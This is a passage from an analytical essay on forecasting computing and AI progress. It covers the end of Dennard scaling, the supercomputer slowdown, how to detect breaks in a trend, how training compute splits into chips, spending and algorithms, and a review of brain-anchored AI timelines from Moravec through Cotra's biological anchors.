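The earlier growth depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. The power a transistor uses when switching is proportional to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor s, they can divide C and V by s and multiply f by s. Each transistor then uses 1/s² as much power. Since s² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

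The rule failed when voltage stopped falling. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and at room temperature, lowering its switching threshold by roughly 70 to 100 millivolts raises that leakage tenfold. By the early 2000s leakage was too large for engineers to keep lowering the threshold, and the supply voltage could not fall much unless the threshold fell too. With V fixed and f still rising by s, the heat per square millimetre grows by s², doubling with every generation of chips.

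Some of this was visible in advance. Intel's fastest PC chip used about 16 watts in 1993 and 115 watts in 2004, which is close to the most heat a fan in an ordinary computer can remove. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, an Intel executive, warned that if trends continued, chips would match the power density of a nuclear reactor within a few years. Yet the semiconductor industry's roadmap that year projected clock speeds of about 11.5 GHz for 2010. The experts knew about the problem but expected to get around it, as they had with earlier ones.

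A forecaster with only the clock speeds would have noticed later. From the nine yearly changes up to the end of 2002, the drift is 0.43 and the volatility 0.21. The random-walk formula with uncorrelated shocks then gives:

| End of year | Median forecast | 95% interval | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 4.7 GHz | 2.9 to 7.7 GHz | 3.2 GHz |
| 2004 | 7.2 GHz | 3.4 to 15 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2005 | 11 GHz | 4.3 to 28 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
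| 2006 | 17 GHz | 5.4 to 52 GHz | 3.8 GHz |

The actual speed leaves the interval at the end of 2005, or a year later with θ = 0.63. Intel had cancelled its next single-core design in May 2004 and its planned 4 GHz chip that October. Anyone who followed the engineering news could have known that the trend was breaking at least a year before the statistics showed it clearly.

The number of transistors per chip kept growing, and chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. Parallel work such as AI therefore kept getting faster and cheaper, while programs that run one step at a time gained little. The break ruined forecasts of quantities that depended on faster clocks, but not of those that needed only more transistors.

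### The supercomputer slowdown

Twice a year since 1993, the Top500 list has ranked supercomputers by their speed at solving a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Growth was very steady for two decades and then slowed:

| Machine | June 1993 | June 2013 | June 2025 | Yearly growth, 1993–2013 | Yearly growth, 2013–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 60 billion FLOP/s | 34 quadrillion FLOP/s | 1.74 quintillion FLOP/s | 94% | 39% |
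| 500th | 0.42 billion FLOP/s | 97 trillion FLOP/s | 2.4 quadrillion FLOP/s | 85% | 31% |

In 2013, the trend in the speed of the fastest machine pointed to a quintillion FLOP/s in mid-2018. The Frontier machine reached that speed in 2022. By 2025, the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 55.

The slowdown appeared first at the bottom of the list. The 500th machine's speed grew about 94% a year until 2008 and about 61% a year over the next five years, while the record speed stayed close to its trend. A few governments were still paying for ever larger machines, which hid the slowdown in the underlying hardware.

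Splitting the trend into its causes would have helped as well. The fastest machine's power use grew 21% a year, from about 0.85 megawatts in 1997 to 17.8 megawatts in 2013. Speed per watt grew 58% a year, and the two rates multiply to give the 91% yearly growth in speed over that period. For power use to keep growing at the same rate, the fastest machine would have had to use about 175 megawatts by 2025, but it used about 30. Yearly growth in speed per watt also fell, to about 33%.

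Growth in the performance of AI supercomputers did not slow in this way. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months since 2019, and that xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts by March 2025, ten times as much as the fastest machine on the Top500 list. The limit on power thus came largely from what governments would pay, and companies with more money exceeded it. The list also became less representative, because entry is voluntary and many companies and Chinese laboratories do not submit their largest machines. Part of the measured slowdown may therefore be a change in who takes part.

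### Telling a break from noise

A break in the growth rate is hard to detect early because its effect starts small. If the drift changes by δ, the cost moves away from the old forecast by nδ after n years. Random shocks also accumulate, with a standard deviation of K√(n + n²/m), where K is the volatility and m is the number of past yearly changes. The gap grows faster than the noise but may take years to stand out.

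Suppose the yearly fall in transistor costs halves, from a drift of −0.50 to −0.25. With a volatility of 0.24 and 37 past changes, the average gap between actual and forecast costs takes four to five years to leave the 95% interval. With θ = 0.63, it takes more than eight years. In about half of cases, the break takes even longer to detect because of random shocks. Detection also takes longer for a noisier technology, such as computer memory.

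Checking more often creates more false alarms. If a forecaster tests each new yearly change at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 40%. Searching for the date of the break has a similar effect, because some part of any random series looks like a turning point. A change of about two standard errors is significant at the 5% level if the forecaster knows the date beforehand, but the threshold rises to about three if the forecaster picks the most striking date from the middle 70% of the record. The same caution applies to the break that analysts found in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026.

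A break in a trend is more credible if it has a known cause, if that cause was at work before the numbers changed, and if the break also shows up in other series that depend on the first. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, used a statistical test to find that the decline in costs accelerated in about 2010. The timing fits the arrival of SpaceX's rockets, which is better evidence than the test alone. The study projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 now to $300 in 2040. This projection relies on the faster trend, which has only about 15 years of data.

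### Reacting too early or too late

Once a forecaster suspects a break, keeping the old data and discarding it both have drawbacks. Suppose the drift in the transistor record may have changed five years ago. A forecaster can estimate the drift from the last five changes, which are noisy, or from all 37, most of which may be out of date.

If nothing has changed, discarding the old data makes the typical error of a ten-year forecast about 54% larger on a logarithmic scale. If the drift has halved to −0.25, keeping all the data makes the forecast too optimistic by a factor of almost nine. The two choices do equally well if the drift has changed by about 0.12, for example from −0.50 to −0.38, and discarding the old data does better if the change is larger. Longer windows did better in Farmer and Lafond's tests, so the default should be to keep the old data until there is a specific reason to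 drop it.

A forecaster who puts the chance of a break at 30% can draw 30% of the simulated futures from the new trend and 70% from the old one, then change the shares as evidence arrives. The resulting distribution is wider and often lopsided, which accurately reflects what the forecaster knows.

One mistake may also be worse than the other. A weather service that wrongly assumes slower progress sets aside too much money for its next computer and can spend what is left over on something else. If it misses a real slowdown, it gets a computer that is too small for its new model. It therefore has reason to plan for a slowdown well before the evidence is conclusive.

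### What physical limits can date

Physics sets firm limits on computing. For example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Such a limit determines how much improvement remains, but predicting when progress will reach it also requires a forecast of the rate of improvement. A chip design that can become 200 times more efficient has 7.6 doublings left. It would reach its limit in 15 years if efficiency doubled every two years, or in 23 years if it doubled every three. If the estimate of 200 is off by a factor of ten, the 23-year forecast shifts by about ten years.

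Dates for the end of a trend are usually too late if they are based on fundamental physical limits, because costs tend to stop the trend first. Light travels 7.5 centimetres during one tick of a 4 GHz clock, several times the width of a processor, so the speed of light would have allowed considerably faster clocks. Clock speeds stopped rising because buyers would not pay to cool hotter chips. The useful warning came from comparing the measured rise in chip heat with a practical limit, the heat a cheap fan can remove.

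A limit also applies only to a particular way of doing something. The limit on voltage ended the growth of clock speeds, but computing kept growing because chip makers could add cores instead. Some supposed limits are only assumptions. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) found that energy modellers had repeatedly assumed minimum costs for renewable power, and that actual costs later fell below those minimums.

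## From chip trends to the compute available for AI

Most of the growth in AI training compute has come from developers buying more chips and running them for longer, so even a perfect forecast of chip price-performance would not account for it. The number of chips developers buy and how long they run them are much harder to forecast than chip price-performance.

### Training compute as a product

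Training compute is the product of four factors:

C = p · H · u · T,

where p is peak FLOP/s per dollar of hardware, H the dollars of hardware, u the fraction of peak speed achieved and T the running time in seconds. An H100 at $26,000 offers about 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who runs $1 billion of them at 40% of peak for 100 days gets

3.8 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

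The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the continuous growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of C. The variances of the logarithms also add, but only if the factors are independent, and these are not. When buyers want more chips than factories can make, extra spending partly goes into higher prices, so p falls as H rises. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Prices also affect spending, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how cheaper computing has attracted so much extra use that total spending keeps climbing.

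### How much of the growth comes from chips

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth is a continuous rate of ln 5 = 1.61. Chip price-performance has grown 49% a year, a continuous rate of 0.40, so better chips account for 25% of the growth in compute. If price-performance grew 37% a year, which is closer to the older chip estimates, better chips would account for 20%.

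Epoch AI also found that training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year. What remains must come mostly from buying more hardware:

| Factor | Growth per year | Continuous rate | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.40 | 25% |
| Running time | 1.4-fold | 0.34 | 21% |
| Dollars of hardware (remainder) | 2.4-fold | 0.87 | 54% |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 1.61 | 100% |

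The remainder also includes any change in the fraction of peak speed achieved and any speed gained by training with fewer bits. Epoch AI's separate estimate that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year gives some support to the split. That cost depends on the number of chips and how long the run occupies them, and the table implies growth of 2.4 × 1.4, or about 3.4-fold a year. The match is only rough, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the others in 2020. Epoch AI also has little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025.

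Moore's law alone is therefore a poor guide to the growth of AI training compute. Over five years, growth of 49% a year multiplies compute by about 7, while fivefold growth each year multiplies it by 3,125. The fivefold rate depends on increases in spending and running time as well as better technology. If spending and running time stopped growing, a hundredfold increase in training compute would take about 11.5 years instead of just under three.

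### Why spending cannot be extrapolated like chip cost

Transistor costs can fall for decades, but growth in spending is limited by people's income and savings, and by whether investors expect a return. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. If that spending grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach $33 trillion in four years, close to a third of current world output.

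A single developer can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its computing. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading companies together start with 20% of the world's stock and keep quadrupling theirs each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. Even with better chips, quadrupling the total every year would require capital spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Its dashboard more optimistically describes the trends in compute and cost as set to continue through 2030.

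AI companies have so far kept finding the money for more compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But in June the same source projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend more on borrowing.

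Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that borrowing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt for an Anthropic expansion announced when the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. Google and the chip company Broadcom, which both gain from the expansion, promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stopped. Broadcom backed most of the debt for the chips, and lenders accepted 5.75% interest on that part. They wanted 8.5% on the remainder, which lacked Broadcom's support and also ranked behind the backed debt for repayment. The deal is good evidence that a fast-growing company can borrow tens of billions of dollars, but weak evidence about borrowing trillions, since the guarantors would have to take on far larger risks.

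### Running time, chips and power

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in training compute to end. Suppose a developer wants a model ready on a fixed date. A run of length L must start L before that date, so a longer run uses older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful work done is proportional to L · e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. If the yearly rate is 0.40 for chips and 1.10 for algorithms (a threefold yearly gain), g is 1.50 and the best length is 0.67 years, or eight months. Epoch AI estimates the economic limit at about nine months and expects the longest runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

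Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI's data show that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Supply can still jump. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Training also competes with other uses. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, which would have put GPT-5's pretraining at about 10²⁷ FLOP. The analyst Josh You estimated that a run of that size would have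 occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and did not expect one until 2027. Short of chips, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and improved the model by other means.

Power limits growth mainly because connecting a site takes time. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, and costs $38 billion up front. Builders need land with a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment already arranged, so Anthropic spread its expansion across five sites under several developers. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growing 2.5-fold annually. Because of these lead times, anyone making a forecast can look up most of the large sites due to open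 within two years, but can't do the same for 2030.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency since a reference date. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, that gives 15-fold annual growth in effective compute.

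Algorithmic efficiency can't be observed directly, so one approach, which Epoch AI has used, estimates it from trends in capability scores and training compute. It attributes to software any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year on some scale, and ten times as much compute adds 10 points when the algorithms stay the same. If compute grows fivefold in a year, it accounts for about 7 of the 12 points. The other 5 points equal the gain from half an order of magnitude more compute, so algorithms improved 3.2-fold. If ten times as much compute adds only 8 points, the same calculation gives 6.3-fold. In this example, underestimating the effect of compute by 20% doubles the estimate of algorithmic progress.

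Experiments avoid this problem by changing algorithms while holding compute fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a reduction of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, whereas threefold yearly progress would have given 729-fold.

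The small scale may explain much of that gap. Grok 4 used 50 million times as much compute. Patel and Han point out that many inventions in model design mattered because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models does not measure. Careful data selection, however, may help small models more than large ones, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text. The experiment also left out the companies' unpublished methods and all the later stages of training.

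Data could also become a constraint. Developers can filter the internet only so many times. If AI-written text is a poor substitute for new human text, the largest source of gains in this experiment would run out. Patel and Han did not test this possibility and know of no particular reason to expect it.

The recent acceleration in OpenAI's loss figures suggests the opposite. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from efficiency without knowing how much compute went into each model.

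### Simulating effective compute

A small simulation shows which of these uncertainties matter. It projects four years ahead and gives every input a log-normal distribution. The chip range is Epoch AI's 90% interval, and the other ranges are judgements. The median for spending growth is between the past 2.4-fold rate and the 70% a year by which the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending.

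| Input | Median | 90% range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per dollar | 1.49-fold a year | 1.36 to 1.66 | 2% |
| Dollars of hardware | 2-fold a year | 1.25 to 3.2 | 54% |
| Running time | 1.2-fold in total | 0.9 to 1.6 | 1% |
| Fraction of peak achieved | No change | 0.75 to 1.33 in total | 1% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year | 2 to 4.5 | 41% |

1. Draw one yearly growth factor each for chips, spending and algorithms, and raise it to the fourth power.
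2. Draw the total changes in running time and in the fraction of peak speed.
3. Multiply everything except algorithms to get the growth in training compute, then multiply by algorithms to get effective compute.
4. Repeat 100,000 times and read off the percentiles.

If the inputs are independent, training compute grows 95-fold at the median, with a 90% range from 13-fold to about 670-fold. Growing fivefold a year for four more years would give 625-fold, and the chance of growth at least that large is about 6%. Effective compute grows 7,700-fold, with a range from 600-fold to 98,000-fold.

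That range extends a factor of 12.8 either side of the median. Knowing future chip price-performance exactly would reduce that factor only to 12.4, while knowing spending exactly would reduce it to 5.6. Even if the chip range were twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, chips would account for only 9% of the variance. Spending accounts for 92% of the variance in training compute alone.

Two of the program's assumptions affect the forecast more than the chip data does. The first is that each growth rate stays the same for all four years, because an investment boom or a productive line of research tends to last. If the program drew new rates every year, good and bad years would cancel out, and the range would shrink to less than fourfold either side. The second is that spending and algorithms are independent, although money pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms. With a correlation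 of 0.5 between them, the range widens to 22-fold either side.

### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Companies that use AI may care less about training compute than about the price of getting a task done. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast that price falls using benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, then fitted

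log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the fraction right divided by the fraction wrong. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time at a constant score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among models that offered the best value.

To estimate the part due to algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found an improvement of about threefold a year. Epoch AI's figure for training is the same, but this estimate measures the computing needed to run a model. A developer can reduce that by training a smaller model for longer, which raises the cost of training. The estimate also counts distillation, in which a new model learns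 from the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation makes an existing level of performance cheaper, but that alone is not evidence that the next level has become cheaper to reach.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found a faster fall in price, about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. The fall was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It also slows with time since models first reached the score, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it. An average therefore depends on how many recently reached scores it includes. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated a fall of anywhere from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it used prices per token. Newer models often write many more tokens before they answer, so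 the price of a finished task falls more slowly.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, and that about half of the progress on the science test coincided with higher spending per question. A firm content with today's quality might pay 8 to 20 cents next year for work that now costs a dollar, but a firm that always wants the strongest model can expect to pay more.

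## Dating AI by comparing computers with brains

To predict the date of human-level AI from a forecast of computing power, a forecaster also needs to know how much computing such an AI requires. Since the 1970s, forecasters have often based this figure on the human brain. They estimate how much computation a brain does, then extend the trend in computing per dollar to find the year when a machine that powerful becomes affordable.

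### Moravec's moving target

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina checks about a million points for edges or motion, ten times a second.
2. A program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
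3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴.

The last step assumes that all brain tissue does as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec supported the result by comparing it with Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the estimated computing power of a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain used its power with one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so the check is weak.

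Moravec had reached lower figures before. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls how both the estimate and the date changed:

| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A national project costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
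| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |

The hardware forecasts did well. ASCI Red, a supercomputer at an American weapons laboratory, passed 10¹² operations per second at the end of 1996. A $699 graphics card passed 10¹³ in 2017. In 2025 NVIDIA's RTX 5090 reached 10¹⁴ at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. The match with the forecasts is rough, because a graphics card must be installed in a computer and is less flexible than the general-purpose machines Moravec had in mind.

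The date depended heavily on the growth rate. Moravec observed that the doubling time had shrunk from two years to 18 months and then to about 12 months. If $1,000 bought 300 million instructions per second in 1998, it would take 18.3 doublings for the same amount to buy 10¹⁴. That would happen in 2016 with a doubling time of 12 months, in 2025 with 18 months, and in 2034 with two years.

The early versions failed as forecasts of AI. No machine showed human-level intelligence when supercomputers reached 10¹² or 10¹³, and by then Moravec had raised the estimate. Progress also came in an unexpected order. Moravec's scale ran from insects through fish to humans, but by 2023 AI systems were writing fluent essays and working code while robots still struggled with household chores.

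Moravec also underestimated how much people would spend on computers to develop AI. He thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human, so AI would have to wait for cheaper machines. He did expect manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the result into each robot. For a human-level robot, the training computer would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second. If xAI's Grok 4 took 100 days to train, its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP required an average of about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, some 600 times as many.

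In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson had pointed out this gap in the argument. He asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the largest one available to any researcher. If it depended on the largest, a forecaster would need to predict budgets as well as prices.

### Kurzweil's two dates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020. By 2029, he expected a machine to pass the Turing test, which requires convincing human judges in conversation that it is a person.

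Kurzweil's hardware forecast was far too optimistic. In 2020, $1,000 in 1999 dollars bought about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of 32-bit graphics hardware, roughly 1/300 of what he had forecast. Closing that gap would take about 20 years if price-performance doubled every two and a half years. Kurzweil had expected doubling times to keep shrinking, but they lengthened.

Kurzweil's AI forecast has held up better than his hardware forecast. Its 2029 deadline has not arrived, and that date is now within the range that mainstream forecasters discuss. But this is little evidence that the method works. Moravec's hardware arrived roughly on time without bringing human-level AI, whereas Kurzweil's AI date looks reasonable although his hardware is decades late. If a lack of cheap computers as powerful as the brain had been holding AI back, the hardware and AI forecasts should have succeeded or failed together.

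### From one line to many

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, replaced the single estimate with a range in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The computing it needs depends on how much detail matters:

| What the simulation includes | FLOP/s needed | Year $1 million would buy it |
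|---|---|---|
| Neurons that send pulses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought that one of the first three levels would be enough. These levels span a factor of ten million, but their dates are only 25 years apart because they are based on computing per dollar doubling about every year. Actual growth has been slower. At the H100's 2025 price, $1 million buys roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1/26 of the level that the roadmap dated to 2019.

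Sandberg's *Monte Carlo Model of Brain Emulation Development* (2014) turned the range into a probability distribution. Its inputs include the computing needed, the growth of computing per dollar, the project's budget, and the progress of scanning and neuroscience. Each run gives the date when all the requirements are met. Assuming that emulation eventually happens, the model gives a 10% chance of it before 2040, 25% before 2047, 50% before 2059 and 75% before 2074.

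Brain emulation cannot happen until computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. If each has an even chance of being ready by 2050, and their delays are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is only 12.5%. A forecast from hardware alone therefore gives the earliest possible date for emulation. AI developers do not have to copy a brain, however, so their systems could arrive sooner.

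### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate the compute needed to train an AI, rather than the computing power of the finished machine. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

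Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model with the algorithms of 2020. Her central estimate of the brain's computation was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Cotra assumed a model would need ten times the brain's computation because human designs were probably less efficient.

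For most of her estimates, she then used

training FLOP = F × H × D,

where F is the computation for each second of experience, D is the number of pieces of training data, and H is the effective horizon. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word, but months for learning a profession.

For example, with F = 10¹⁶, a horizon of 3 × 10⁴ seconds (about eight hours) and 22 trillion pieces of data, the product is about 7 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra's full calculation multiplies whole distributions and gives a median of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for this case.

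Cotra combined six such estimates, or anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises their medians:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
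| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime estimate starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised it about a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more data than people do and partly because human technology usually takes far more resources to make than its natural counterpart. For evolution, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ FLOP/s, assuming the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a tiny worm.

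The most compute-intensive training run of 2019 had used about 10²³ FLOP without producing transformative AI, so she also ruled out smaller compute requirements and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and is one reason the anchor has a low weight.

The other half of the model predicts when someone will be able to afford the training run. Cotra assumed that:

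- computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years until it had improved a millionfold;
- better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit;
- spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it equalled 1% of the largest economy's output.

At these rates, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, or 1.3 doublings. The model gave a 10% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

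Two years later she moved it to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*), and raised her probability for a date by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Cotra (2022) explains in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she did so mainly because she no longer required a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. She also found that her starting figure for computing per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. At 2.5-fold annual growth, correcting it makes the forecast date only about two and a half years earlier.

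### Three anchors, three growth rates

A simplified version needs only a starting point, an anchor and a growth rate. If effective compute was C₀ in mid-2020 and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches an anchor A after

log(A / C₀) / log g years.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Starting there gives these dates:

| Anchor | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
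|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10²⁸ | 2031 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | 2048 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 2064 | 2051 | 2037 |

At the slowest rate, the medium-horizon anchor gives a date close to the full model's median. Cotra assigned 65% of the weight to that anchor and those requiring less computation, so the full model's median falls within the medium-horizon distribution.

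The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, but their dates span only 33 years at the slowest growth rate (2.5-fold a year) and 13 years at the fastest (10.7-fold). A tenfold error in an anchor moves its date by two and a half years at the slowest rate and by one year at the fastest. The growth rate matters more, since going from the slowest to the fastest moves the date for the medium-horizon anchor by 17 years.

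### How the assumptions fared

Cotra's forecast of training compute was accurate. She started from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. With two doublings by 2025 and a $1 billion budget, the largest training run would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶.

This accuracy came partly from errors that cancelled out. A $26,000 H100 that runs at 40% of peak for four years delivers about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nearly five times what Cotra had assumed for 2025. At that price, Grok 4's run used up about $260 million of chips instead of $1 billion. Spending has also grown much faster than the doubling every two years that she assumed from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which means they double about every seven months, although that trend covers the years since 2020.

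The forecast's large error was in algorithms. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Alexander, 2026), using John Crox's comparison of it with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, and algorithmic efficiency had grown threefold instead of 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the underestimate. Most of the remainder comes from longer training runs, which the model left out. Epoch AI now estimates that effective compute grows even faster, at 15-fold a year.

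Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she thought narrow benchmarks would overstate progress on harder tasks. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Later research found faster gains on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remained. Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have moved the medium-horizon date in the simplified model from 2048 to 2042.

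Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, did no better when they predicted hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress in a 2022 tournament. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, put their median answers into Cotra's model and got a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Some of those answers were already inaccurate by 2023, although the superforecasters made their predictions later than Cotra and for an earlier date.

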